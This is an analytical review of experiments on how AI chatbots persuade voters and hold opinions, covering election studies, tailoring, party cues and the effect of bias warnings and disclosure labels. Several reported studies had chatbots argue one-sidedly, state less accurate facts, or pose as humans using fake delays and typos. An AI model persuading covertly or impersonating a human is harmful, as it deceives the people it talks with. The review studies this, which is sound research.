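The chatbots' facts were not always correct. An AI fact-checker scored the pro-Trump chatbot's statements 22.5 points lower out of 100 than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The chatbots for right-leaning candidates also scored lower in the other two countries, by about 2 points in Canada and about 6 in Poland. Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasion, but they did not randomly vary how accurate the chatbots were. A subheading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* is therefore too strong when it describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling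 the truth or lying".

### Why Americans moved less

Part of the difference arises because only the American experiment included conversations about the candidates' personal qualities, which were less persuasive than conversations about policy. Among Americans who discussed policy, the gap between opposing chatbots was about 3.8 points, which is a fairer comparison with the 10 points in Canada and Poland.

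The attempt to reduce turnout may also have muddled the American chatbots' message. A Harris supporter could hear that Trump was the better candidate and that voting was not worth the trouble in the same conversation. Many Americans also started at one end of the scale, where only one of the two chatbots could move them much, and this narrows the gap.

Party identity plausibly explains much of the rest. After the conversations, about nine in ten Americans chose Harris or Trump, while about half of the Poles chose nobody or someone other than Trzaskowski or Nawrocki in the first round. Many of the Polish "opponents" therefore had a different favourite and only leaned towards one of the two, so they could change their answer without deserting a party. Americans' stable feelings about Democrats and Republicans also fit this explanation.

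Another possibility is that Americans had little left to learn about the candidates. Voters had followed Trump for years, and Harris was the sitting vice-president, whereas Carney had become Liberal leader only weeks before the Canadian election. A fact is unlikely to change someone's mind if they have already heard it and perhaps found an answer to it.

Americans were easier to persuade on other political questions. In the week before the presidential election, Lin and colleagues ran an experiment with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This experiment did have control groups, which talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. Among strong opponents of the measure, talking to a chatbot that argued for it raised support by 14.8 points relative to their control group. Chen and colleagues also found large effects on American views of immigration and the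 minimum wage. But the psychedelics measure involved neither famous candidates nor strong party loyalties, so it can't show whether the candidates' fame or party loyalty held back the effect in the presidential race.

Experiments in other American elections could test whether party identity or familiarity with the candidates explains why chatbots had only a small effect on voters in the presidential race. In a party primary, voters choose between candidates from their own party, some of them very well known. In many congressional races, the candidates carry party labels but few people know much about them. If party identity explains the small effect, chatbots should move voters a lot in the primary and little in the congressional race. If familiarity explains it, the results should be reversed.

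Researchers could also ask participants which of the chatbot's facts were new to them, and randomly assign which chatbots discourage voting. The existing data show smaller effects among politically involved people, but those people tend to have both firmer loyalties and more knowledge, and either could explain the difference.

### Whether opponents or supporters move most

Written messages are a useful comparison because they can't respond to a reader's objections. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans for *LLM-Generated Messages Can Persuade Humans on Policy Issues* (2025). According to Stanford Sociology, participants rated their support for a policy, read a short message and rated the policy again. The messages came from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or ordinary people, while control groups read an unrelated text. The policies included a public smoking ban, a carbon tax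 and an assault weapons ban.

The AI messages changed attitudes more than the unrelated text did, and Walsh (2025) reports that they were about as persuasive as messages by humans (*AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*). These averages do not show whose views changed. If most of the change came from people who already supported the policy, the pattern would be the reverse of the one in the three elections, though both could be real.

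Suppose supporters accept arguments more readily than opponents, so that a message moves supporters 10% of the way to full agreement but opponents only 3% of the way.

| | Starting point (0–100) | Room to move | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy supporter | 65 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Policy opponent | 20 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Candidate's supporter | 95 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Candidate's opponent | 5 | 95 | 2.9 |

Supporters move most on the policy and opponents move most on the candidate, although each group is exactly as receptive in both cases. The only difference is that the candidate's supporters start near the top of the scale, so they have little room to move up.

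Which group moves more also depends on the outcome measured. In the American election experiment, opponents moved more in their preference between the candidates, but supporters moved more in their likelihood of voting. A researcher who measured only likelihood of voting would have concluded that the chatbots mainly influenced people who already agreed with them.

The format and design of the experiments could add to the difference. A chatbot can answer an opponent's particular objection, while the writer of a fixed message has to guess what it might be. Researchers who compare answers before and after a conversation, without using a control group, can also mistake ordinary inconsistency for persuasion. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and someone who starts at 100, the top of the scale, can only stay there or come down. Together, these effects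 make opponents seem more persuadable and supporters less so.

In Poland, when the pro-Nawrocki chatbot could not use facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points away from him. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot, which may have made a weak case. But if supporters were just giving milder answers the second time, and opponents did the same, persuasion would account for only about 7 points of the 10-point shift among Polish opponents, which would still be a large effect.

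### Do the results count against motivated reasoning?

David Rand, one of the senior authors of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, and his colleagues argued in their response to referees that their results are "starkly inconsistent" with theories of politically motivated reasoning. Under those theories, unwelcome facts should have little effect on partisans. In the experiments, removing facts removed much of the persuasion, and opponents moved more than supporters.

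On average, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved towards that candidate, with no sign of backfire. These results count against the idea that partisans don't respond to the other side's evidence, but they are compatible with Kunda's milder account, in which commitment makes people harder, but not impossible, to persuade.

To test whether voters are more receptive to their own side, researchers need to compare how far the same people move in response to equally good arguments for and against it. The gap between voters who talked to opposing chatbots doesn't measure this. Suppose every voter moves 6 points toward their own candidate after talking to that candidate's chatbot, but only 2 points away after talking to the opponent's. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot would end up 8 points from those who talked to the pro-Harris one, and the gap among Harris supporters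 would be the same. The equal gaps would look like parallel updating, even though everyone was three times as receptive to their own side. A neutral control group for each set of supporters would reveal the difference, provided the voters had room to move in both directions.

The ballot-measure experiment comes closer to a fair test, because it had control groups and gave people with strong views only arguments against their position. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points (interval 6.0 to 23.7) and strong supporters moved 5.6 points (2.3 to 8.9). People with less extreme views ended up 22.7 points apart depending on which chatbot they talked to, or about 11 points in each direction if the two chatbots were equally persuasive. Strong opinions therefore did not prevent persuasion, though they may have reduced it among supporters. It is uncertain how far this applies to party loyalty, because few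 people's place in a group depends on their opinion of psychedelics.

The experiments can't settle Kahan's version of the theory either, because Lin and colleagues varied the arguments but not what the evidence meant for the participant's group. The results show that reasons can move partisans, but they don't show whether partisans judge those reasons impartially.

### Private conversations with volunteers

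The setting gave participants little reason to defend their group. They had volunteered for a study, knew they would talk to an AI, and answered in confidence. No friends or fellow party members were watching, so a Trump supporter could concede that Harris had a point without losing their respect. Someone who has to explain a change of mind at home or at church might react differently.

Participants also did not know at the start that the chatbot had taken a side. Nature Asia (2025) reports that they knew it would try to persuade them, but the instructions described it as neutral and non-judgemental. The researchers revealed its purpose afterwards. Some people must have guessed as they read its arguments, but they began with no explicit reason to treat it as an out-group source. A warning that the chatbot favoured the other party, or a message about where their own party's leaders stood,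 might have made them more resistant.

The voting figures are stated intentions, not actual votes, because Lin and colleagues explained the experiment to participants before election day to avoid influencing the result. They acknowledge that the effects in the United States were not much larger than those of traditional political advertisements. They also expect that campaigns would struggle to get opposing voters to talk to such a chatbot.

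## Tailored messages and opposing party leaders

In experiments on American political opinions, tailoring a message to the group it targets has usually added little to its persuasive effect. When partisans learned that their own leader opposed a policy, their support for it fell, but arguments for the policy still moved them about as much as before.

### Four ways to make the same case

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared a generic message with three methods that should work better. In May 2024 they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans, and another with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view in one of four ways:

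- a single generic message;
- a single message customised to the participant's age, religion, income, job, home town, party and ideology, among other details;
- a six-turn debate in which the model argued its side;
- a six-turn motivational interview, a counselling technique in which the model asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change, and added no arguments.

Control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected each of the four methods to work better than the one listed before it, with the interview working best. Instead, the generic message, the customised message and the debate had about equal effects. Across the methods, attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points when converted to a 0–100 scale. The interview was often the weakest method, and it had no detectable effect on attitudes to immigration.

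The experiments could reliably detect differences between methods only if they were at least about 1.5 to 2 points. In the UK study of 19 models, personal information added less than half a point, which would have been too small to detect here. The experiments may also have missed a benefit from conversation. In the UK study, a chat with GPT-4o was nearly 50% more persuasive than a written message, but 50% of a 3-point effect is only 1.5 points. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

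No method worked detectably better than the others for people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral. These comparisons are much less precise because each condition had only 49 to 88 liberals. As in the American election experiment, changing someone's opinion did not necessarily improve their view of the other side. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position but became no more willing to see those opponents as reasonable.

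### Speaking as a member of the party

A model can also imitate a member of the reader's group. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 4,955 Americans, balanced between Democrats and Republicans. Each participant read a message about vaccine mandates, one about deporting illegal immigrants and one about whether American elections are rigged. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages in the language of the Democratic or Republican party, without naming the party, and others without an assigned role.

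Matching the voice to the reader's party made little difference on average. Messages in the voice of the reader's own party were more persuasive than those in the other party's voice, by 1.7 points when arguing for a position and 0.6 points when arguing against one. Compared with messages written without a role, messages in the matching voice were 1.2 points more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one. All of these differences could be due to chance.

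The matching voice was clearly more persuasive than the other party's voice in two cases, by 4.3 points for the claim that elections are rigged and by 3.7 points for arguments against vaccine mandates. But on vaccine mandates, the matching voice was no more persuasive than a message without a role, so the gap arose because the other party's voice made the message less persuasive.

This was also a weak test of whether people listen to their own group, because participants correctly identified the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model may have misrepresented or stereotyped partisans' beliefs. A better imitation, or a message from someone readers knew to be a fellow party member, might have a larger effect.

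### When tailoring helps

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

A campaign that guesses its audience's traits therefore takes a risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correctly tailored message is 1 point more persuasive than a generic one, and a wrongly tailored message is 3 points less persuasive. If the campaign guesses correctly 75% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0). Below 75%, sending everyone the generic message would work better.

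The best recent evidence in favour of tailoring comes from a study of financial advice. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers chose in advance, regardless of the participant's own. In some conversations it adapted its style to the participant's personality. In others it framed its arguments around the participant's circumstances and values, while keeping the evidence and recommendation the same. Some participants received both kinds of tailoring, and some neither.

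When the AI tailored its arguments, the share of people who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and rankings moved towards the AI's recommendation. With 120 people on each side of the comparison, the true increase in reconsideration could be from about 12 to 36 percentage points, which is imprecise but still large. Matching the AI's style to people's personalities had no reliable effect on their choices. People who received tailored arguments noticed this and felt more influenced, but they did not rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy.

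Tailoring may have worked better here because people's circumstances affect which investment suits them. Someone who will soon need the money has a good reason to avoid a volatile stock, so an argument that mentions this is more relevant to them. Knowing that someone is a 45-year-old Methodist helps a model much less in explaining why immigration should rise. Political opinions may also be harder to shift than a ranking of three unfamiliar companies, but the experiment did not compare the two.

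Style seems to affect how people feel about an AI more than what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes other experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. A company that judged tailoring by user ratings could conclude that style matters and tailored arguments don't. Rahman and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at people's choices.

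### A report of backfire

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic about committed audiences. Americans rated whether defence spending should change, from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (increase it substantially), before and after talking to a chatbot that argued for cuts, argued for increases or stayed neutral. The researchers report that when the chatbot opposed their values, a third of conservatives and half of liberals moved further from its position, and that people with more extreme views may become entrenched.

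The published counts give little support to this conclusion. The table compares the two groups that should have resisted most with people of the same politics who talked to the neutral chatbot.

| Participants and chatbot | Raised their rating | Lowered it | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 conservatives, chatbot for cuts | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| 35 conservatives, neutral chatbot | 9 | 6 | 20 |
| 62 liberals, chatbot for increases | 23 | 7 | 32 |
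| 68 liberals, neutral chatbot | 9 | 9 | 50 |

After talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, twelve conservatives moved away from its position, but nine moved in the same direction after a neutral chat, and a difference of three people could easily be chance. Wise and colleagues classed the 32 liberals who did not change their rating as cases of backfire, partly because of what they wrote, such as angry replies or a firmer defence of their position. This is evidence of resistance, but not of backfire. After talking to the chatbot that argued for increases, 37% of liberals raised their rating and only 11% lowered it, compared with 13% who lowered it after the neutral chat.

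The design also can't isolate the effect of values. The researchers told both persuasive chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism, so the chatbots differed in which side they argued for. To test whether a clash of values causes backfire, the researchers would need chatbots that argue for the same side but appeal to different values. The counts group people who called themselves slightly liberal with those who called themselves extremely liberal, and do the same for conservatives, so they provide little information about people at the extremes.

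Of the 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not complete the required conversation and survey, and people who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to leave. Wood and Porter's much larger experiments found no backfire on 52 issues, but they tested factual corrections rather than appeals to values, so they don't rule out backfire in this setting. Still, a difference of three people is not enough to establish it.

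### When the party leader disagrees

Coppock's claim of parallel updating leaves open what happens when someone receives both an argument and a group cue. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in September 2021 with more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. According to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), the survey covered 24 issues, including the death penalty, foreign aid and tariffs on Chinese imports.

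The study used a factorial design in which participants saw their party leader's position on each issue, an argument against that position, both, or neither. They then rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. On waterboarding, for instance, some Trump voters learned that Trump supported it, while others read that a 2014 Senate report had concluded that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. The rest saw both or neither.

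An invented example shows why all four groups are necessary. Suppose a city proposes closing a shopping street to cars, and most supporters of the Hill party don't yet know that their leader opposes the plan. The table gives their average support for the plan on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Invented figures | No argument | Argument for the plan | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's position not mentioned | 40 | 47 | +7 |
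| Told that the leader opposes the plan | 30 | 37 | +7 |
| Effect of the leader's position | −10 | −10 | |

The leader's opposition lowered support for the plan but did not make people less responsive to the argument, which raised support by 7 points whether or not they knew the leader's position. Hill supporters who received both the argument and the cue finished at 37, below the 40 of those who received neither. A campaigner who saw only those two numbers might wrongly conclude that the argument had failed, or even backfired.

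If loyalty had blocked the argument, people who received both would have finished close to 30. If they had finished at 32, for example, the argument's effect would have fallen from 7 points to 2. Researchers therefore look at the difference between the two effects in the right-hand column, called the interaction. In the table it is (37 − 30) − (47 − 40) = 0, and in the example it would be 2 − 7 = −5.

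Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found a pattern like the one in the table. Seeing their leader's position moved participants towards it, and arguments against that position moved them away by a similar amount whether or not they had seen it. The result held across issues and demographic groups. In MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, Rand and Tappin write that they had expected participants to be less receptive to the arguments when they knew their leader disagreed. Brailey and Kelly (2024) independently repeated the analysis in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and reached the same result.

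Measuring an interaction takes many people. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups and answers that vary as much as in the first worked example, chance could move the estimate by about 3.5 points either way. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand asked each participant about five issues, which gave them roughly 25,000 answers and a much better chance of detecting a modest loss of receptivity.

### What the leader experiment leaves open

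Rand and Tappin conclude that partisans treat a leader's position and an argument as two separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable, since a voter who usually agrees with a leader can learn something from the leader's opinion. But an interaction of zero between the leader's cue and the argument doesn't show why the cue works. Loyalty could also shift people's views a fixed distance towards their leader's position without changing how much they respond to arguments.

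Some participants must already have known their leader's position, particularly on well-publicised subjects such as border restrictions. For them, the version without a cue in effect included one. This would make the argument's effects with and without the cue look more alike. It can't explain the whole result, because the cues did change attitudes, so many people must have learned their leader's position from them or been reminded of it.

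The cues also gave only the leader's position, without reasons. MIT Sloan notes that in ordinary life, leaders' positions come with justifications and talking points from sympathetic media. A Trump voter who has heard several reasons to support waterboarding may already have an answer to the Senate report. A leader's opinion is also not quite a group norm, because it doesn't show what friends or fellow churchgoers expect.

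A cue might also matter less to people who know more about the policy. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, discuss a long-standing theory that party cues serve as mental shortcuts. The theory predicts that the influence of cues depends on how much policy information people receive, how hard they tend to think, or both, but earlier tests of this prediction gave mixed results. Suppose that in the invented example, the leader's opposition lowered support by 6 points instead of 10 among people who read the argument. Support among people who received both would then be 41 instead of 37, and the argument would raise support more with the cue (11 points) than without it (7 points). This only applies if the information favours the policy, and a neutral description might not.

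### Party over policy

Older experiments seem to show the opposite, that people stop paying attention to a policy once they know their party's position. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave politically committed students a newspaper report about an invented welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus food stamps, housing support and a guaranteed job afterwards. The stringent version paid $250 a month, with a lifetime limit of 18 months and few other benefits.

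In one experiment, 54 liberal students rated a plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan | No party information | With party information |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 4.75 | 3.20 (Republicans support it) |
| Stringent | 3.31 | 5.00 (Democrats support it) |

The liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.44 points without party information, but preferred the stringent plan by 1.80 points with it. Cohen concludes that they gave no weight to the plan's content once they knew their party's position. A separate experiment with conservatives produced a similar reversal.

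These numbers would also fit if the content mattered as much as before, but Republican support lowered the generous plan's rating by 1.55 points and Democratic support raised the stringent plan's by 1.69. Together, the two cues (3.24 points) would outweigh a content effect of 1.44 and reverse the preference. To separate these explanations, Cohen would also have needed to test a generous plan that Democrats supported and a stringent one that Republicans supported.

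Cohen's first experiment did include every combination of plan and supporting party. Liberals preferred the generous plan by 1.20 points when Republicans supported it, but preferred the stringent plan by 0.48 when Democrats supported it. Averaged across the two supporting parties, they preferred the generous plan by only 0.36 points. This is better evidence that the party's position reduced the influence of the content. But Cohen analysed the answers of 72 students, or about nine for each combination of ideology, plan and supporting party. Also, no group rated a plan without party information.

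Another difference is that Cohen changed the details of a policy, which people have to interpret for themselves, while Tappin, Berinsky and Rand added an argument that told people what the evidence implied. Cohen's theory is that a party's position changes what people take a policy to mean, so that a Republican who hears that Republicans support a job-training scheme thinks of useful skills instead of wasted money. This shift in meaning is easiest with an unfamiliar policy, and harder when a message already explains why the policy is good or bad. Cohen's cues were also stronger, because the reports said that 95% of a party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan, and quoted politicians from both parties.

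Both results could therefore be correct. A party can strongly influence how its supporters judge an unfamiliar proposal, and those supporters can still respond to a specific argument against the party's position. But they may not recognise the party's influence. The students in Cohen's study rated the plan's details as a major reason for their opinion, at 5.71 out of 7, and the typical partisan's beliefs as a minor one, at 3.25.

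Leaders may be most influential when they take a position their supporters don't expect. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) played Americans speeches for and against immigration by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and compared them with the same words read by an actor. The leaders influenced listeners beyond the words alone when they gave members of their own party an unexpected message. Cohen's students also liked a plan better when it went against its supporters' usual ideology.

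In the experiment by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, participants learned that their leader disagreed with a paragraph's position on a policy, but they had no particular reason to think an opponent had written it. Doubts about the persuader may have a different effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that they do when people believe a chatbot favours the other party.

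## Telling people the chatbot is on the other side

Americans changed their minds less in a conversation with ChatGPT if they had just read that it was biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that the strongest version of this warning reduced the change by 28%. Labels saying that an AI wrote a message have hardly affected how persuasive the message is, but a short notice that chatbots can be set up to persuade reduced the effect of political conversations by about half.

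### Four screens before a conversation

The experiment ran in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 people. They first read pairs of statements on six economic subjects and chose one from each pair. One statement in each pair was a view the researchers class as a misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, and the other was the usual view among academic economists. Participants rated how much they agreed with their chosen statement, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

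Each participant then discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The model, GPT-4.1, had instructions to win them over to the economists' view without inventing evidence. Before the conversation, a random draw decided which of four screens they saw:

- a blank waiting screen;
- a general notice that AI systems can be biased and that companies try to reduce this, with no mention of left or right;
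- a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party's side;
- a heavy warning that added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph.

In the heavy version, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about Altman's $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and saw the two men at the White House. Independents had to say which party they felt closer to and received the warning written for that party's supporters.

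| Screen | Average change in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Cut compared with blank screen (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | −1.20 | |
| General notice | −1.17 | no detectable cut |
| Light warning | −0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Heavy warning | −0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The heavy warning also made people less likely to abandon a misconception entirely. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen no longer agreed with it at all afterward, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the heavy warning.

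The percentages in the table are less certain than they look, because no group talked to ChatGPT about a neutral topic. As in the election experiments, part of the change may come from people giving milder answers the second time. If this accounted for 0.2 points, the true persuasive effect would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%. The problem doesn't affect the 0.34-point gap between the groups.

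### How warned people argued

People might respond to a supposedly hostile source by making less effort, by brushing its evidence aside or by arguing back. DiGiuseppe and Robison used the number of words people wrote as a measure of effort. To measure arguing and dismissiveness in 2,010 conversations, they had another model compare the conversations in pairs:

1. They paired each conversation at random with 30 others, which made about 60,000 pairs.
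2. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini read each pair and chose the conversation in which the human was more argumentative, or called it a tie. Being argumentative meant disputing claims, demanding reasons or offering counter-arguments. A separate run judged dismissiveness.
3. A Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things from the results of contests between them, turned these judgements into scores.

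If two conversations have scores a and b, and ties are left aside, the chance that the judge picks the one with score a is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a)).

Two conversations with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged the more argumentative, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. The method finds the set of scores that best fits all the judgements. Beating a very argumentative conversation therefore raises a score more than beating a mild one, and the method can rank two conversations that the judge never saw together. Chess ratings work in much the same way. Because each score is uncertain, the researchers drew ten plausible values for every conversation, repeated their analysis with each set and combined the results.

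They had the model compare conversations instead of simply rating each one from 0 to 10. DiGiuseppe and Flynn (2026), in *Scaling Open-Ended Survey Responses Using LLM-Paired Comparisons*, argue that such ratings have no fixed reference point, so a model's quirks can easily distort them. If a model gives an extra point for polished writing, it will distort the rating of every polished text, but it will change a comparison only when the two texts are close. In their test on 1,400 Americans' explanations of why interest rates rise and fall, six models gave more consistent results when they compared answers than when they rated them. But judging economic knowledge is a different task from judging argumentativeness.

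People who saw the heavy warning wrote more and argued more. They were not detectably more dismissive, but this measure was less reliable because few people were dismissive. The result fits Taber and Lodge's account, in which people look for flaws in arguments they oppose. It does not prove that arguing protected anyone from persuasion, because people who remain unconvinced also have more to argue about.

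### Strong and weak partisans

The warning's effect did not detectably differ between strong partisans, who placed themselves at either end of a six-point party scale, and weaker ones. It also did not detectably vary with hostility to the other party, which the researchers measured with statements such as one about wanting to stop spending time with a friend who turned out to support that party.

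The experiment was too small to show that strong and weak partisans respond alike. If half the participants had been strong partisans, chance could have moved the difference between the two groups by about 0.22 standard deviations, as much as the heavy warning's whole effect. The tests also measured only how much the warning weakened persuasion, so they don't show whether strong partisans were harder to persuade in general.

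Republicans who saw the blank screen were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Trump and others had already called AI "woke", so many Republicans may have learned little from the warning. The warning reduced persuasion more among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Labels that name an AI

Before researchers measured how labels affect persuasion, they often asked people what they thought of labelled messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several experiments in which people gave lower ratings to messages or sources labelled as AI. In one, by Teigen and colleagues, people judged the same arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to an AI rather than a human. But people can still move towards the conclusion of an argument they rate poorly.

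In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured how much messages changed people's opinions. In 2024, they showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message had a label attributing it to an "expert AI model", a label attributing it to a human policy expert, or no label. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label (interval −1.73 to 1.96), and by −1.04 points compared with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80).

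Of the participants who saw a label, 92% believed it. Political party made no detectable difference. Unlike participants overall, older people responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed, unpolarised policies so that the messages would have a good chance of persuading people. They also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. A plain "AI" label on a message about abortion or gun control might have a larger effect.

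Labels matter more for pictures than for written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in what they implied by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An apparent photograph is evidence only if the event happened in front of a camera, so it loses most of its value when people learn that an AI made it, whereas a good argument for paying student athletes is just as good if an AI wrote it.

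### A chatbot presented as a human

In three experiments on false or poorly supported beliefs, researchers gave everyone the same AI model but described it in different ways. In Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people talked to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers introduced it as either an AI or an "expert" and varied how human it sounded. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, with no detectable difference between the descriptions. However, only 45% of people in the expert group later wrote something that clearly showed they thought they had talked to a human, and 21% suspected an AI.

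*Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) reports a different result. Participants talked to ChatGPT and were told it was a human expert, a layperson or ChatGPT. They changed their beliefs more when they thought they were talking to a human expert.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. In the study, 554 British and American adults with negative views of COVID-19 vaccines discussed a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Some believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this plausible. Compared with a control group that chatted about the fire service, confidence in the theory fell by 13.8 points when the chatbot was labelled as human and by 7.9 when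 it was labelled as AI.

The researchers had to exclude 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which makes the comparison less fair. They may have been suspicious by nature and so harder to persuade, and similar people in the AI group stayed in the sample. About 180 people remained in the human group, and their confidence fell by an average of 12.9 points. If the 87 had been included and had not changed their minds at all, the average would have been about 8.8, not far from the 7.1 in the AI group.

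People also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their beliefs more. This would fit DiGiuseppe and Robison's result, but Ballot and colleagues asked about neutrality after the conversation, so people may have rated their partner as neutral because they had come to agree with them. None of the three accounts reports whether the effect of the label depended on party or another group commitment.

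### A chatbot from a rival country

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. The Chinese label should have marked the chatbot as an obvious out-group source. GPT-4o then argued against each participant's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. Opinions moved by about 10 points on average, with no detectable difference between the labels.

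Before the conversation, people rated the Chinese model 0.26 standard deviations lower on honesty and good intentions, but just as high on capability. They did not treat it worse once they started talking. Only 10 of 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, and these came in similar proportions from both groups.

Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, the belief that one's nation is exceptional and gets too little recognition. People who scored higher changed their minds less, whichever country the chatbot supposedly came from. This suggests that some people with a strong group commitment are harder to persuade in general, although the effect was small and the researchers had not predicted it.

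National origin may still matter, because the experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.28 standard deviations (about 5 points, or nearly half of the average shift). An effect proportionally as large as the party warning's would have been about 3 points, too small to rule out. The introduction also praised the Chinese model as state of the art, and neither topic obviously involved China's interests. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Chinese label might matter more in a conversation about trade or Taiwan.

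### Warnings about persuasion

A warning can work without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions, such as gun background checks or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5.

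Across both experiments, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this added no detectable protection. Trust in AI hardly changed. Orchinik and Rand do not report whether the warning affected strong partisans differently.

Orchinik and Rand's warnings reduced the shift by about 2 points out of 100. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy party-bias warning removed more, 0.34 points out of 4, equivalent to 8.5 out of 100. Orchinik and Rand's reduction is still larger as a percentage, because the conversations in their study had moved people much less.

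*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a British experiment with 1,500 people that tested a label and a warning. Some participants saw an "AI-generated" label in the European Union's design and a banner throughout the chat. Others learned that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which made it less persuasive. The chatbot had no information about which group a participant was in, so it could not have adapted its arguments to the group.

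The wording and timing of a disclosure probably matter. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots steered 2,012 shoppers towards sponsored books. Labels like those in online shops did little to make the persuasion clear. When the researchers fully explained the persuasion afterwards, most people still kept the book they had chosen.

### Why a party-bias warning works

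The table collects the results. The percentages for Gallegos and colleagues are the label's effect divided by the average effect of the messages.

| What people were told | Difference in persuasion | Did group identity change this? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is biased against your party (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | 28% less | No detectable difference by strength of partisanship |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | 48% less | Not reported |
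| An expert AI wrote this, compared with no label (Gallegos and colleagues) | 1% more (18% less to 20% more) | No detectable difference by party |
| The chatbot is Chinese, compared with American (Liu and colleagues) | No detectable difference | No detectable difference by collective narcissism |
| Your partner is an expert, compared with an AI (Boissin and colleagues) | No detectable difference | Not reported |
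| Your partner is human, compared with an AI (Ballot and colleagues) | Nearly twice as much | Not reported |

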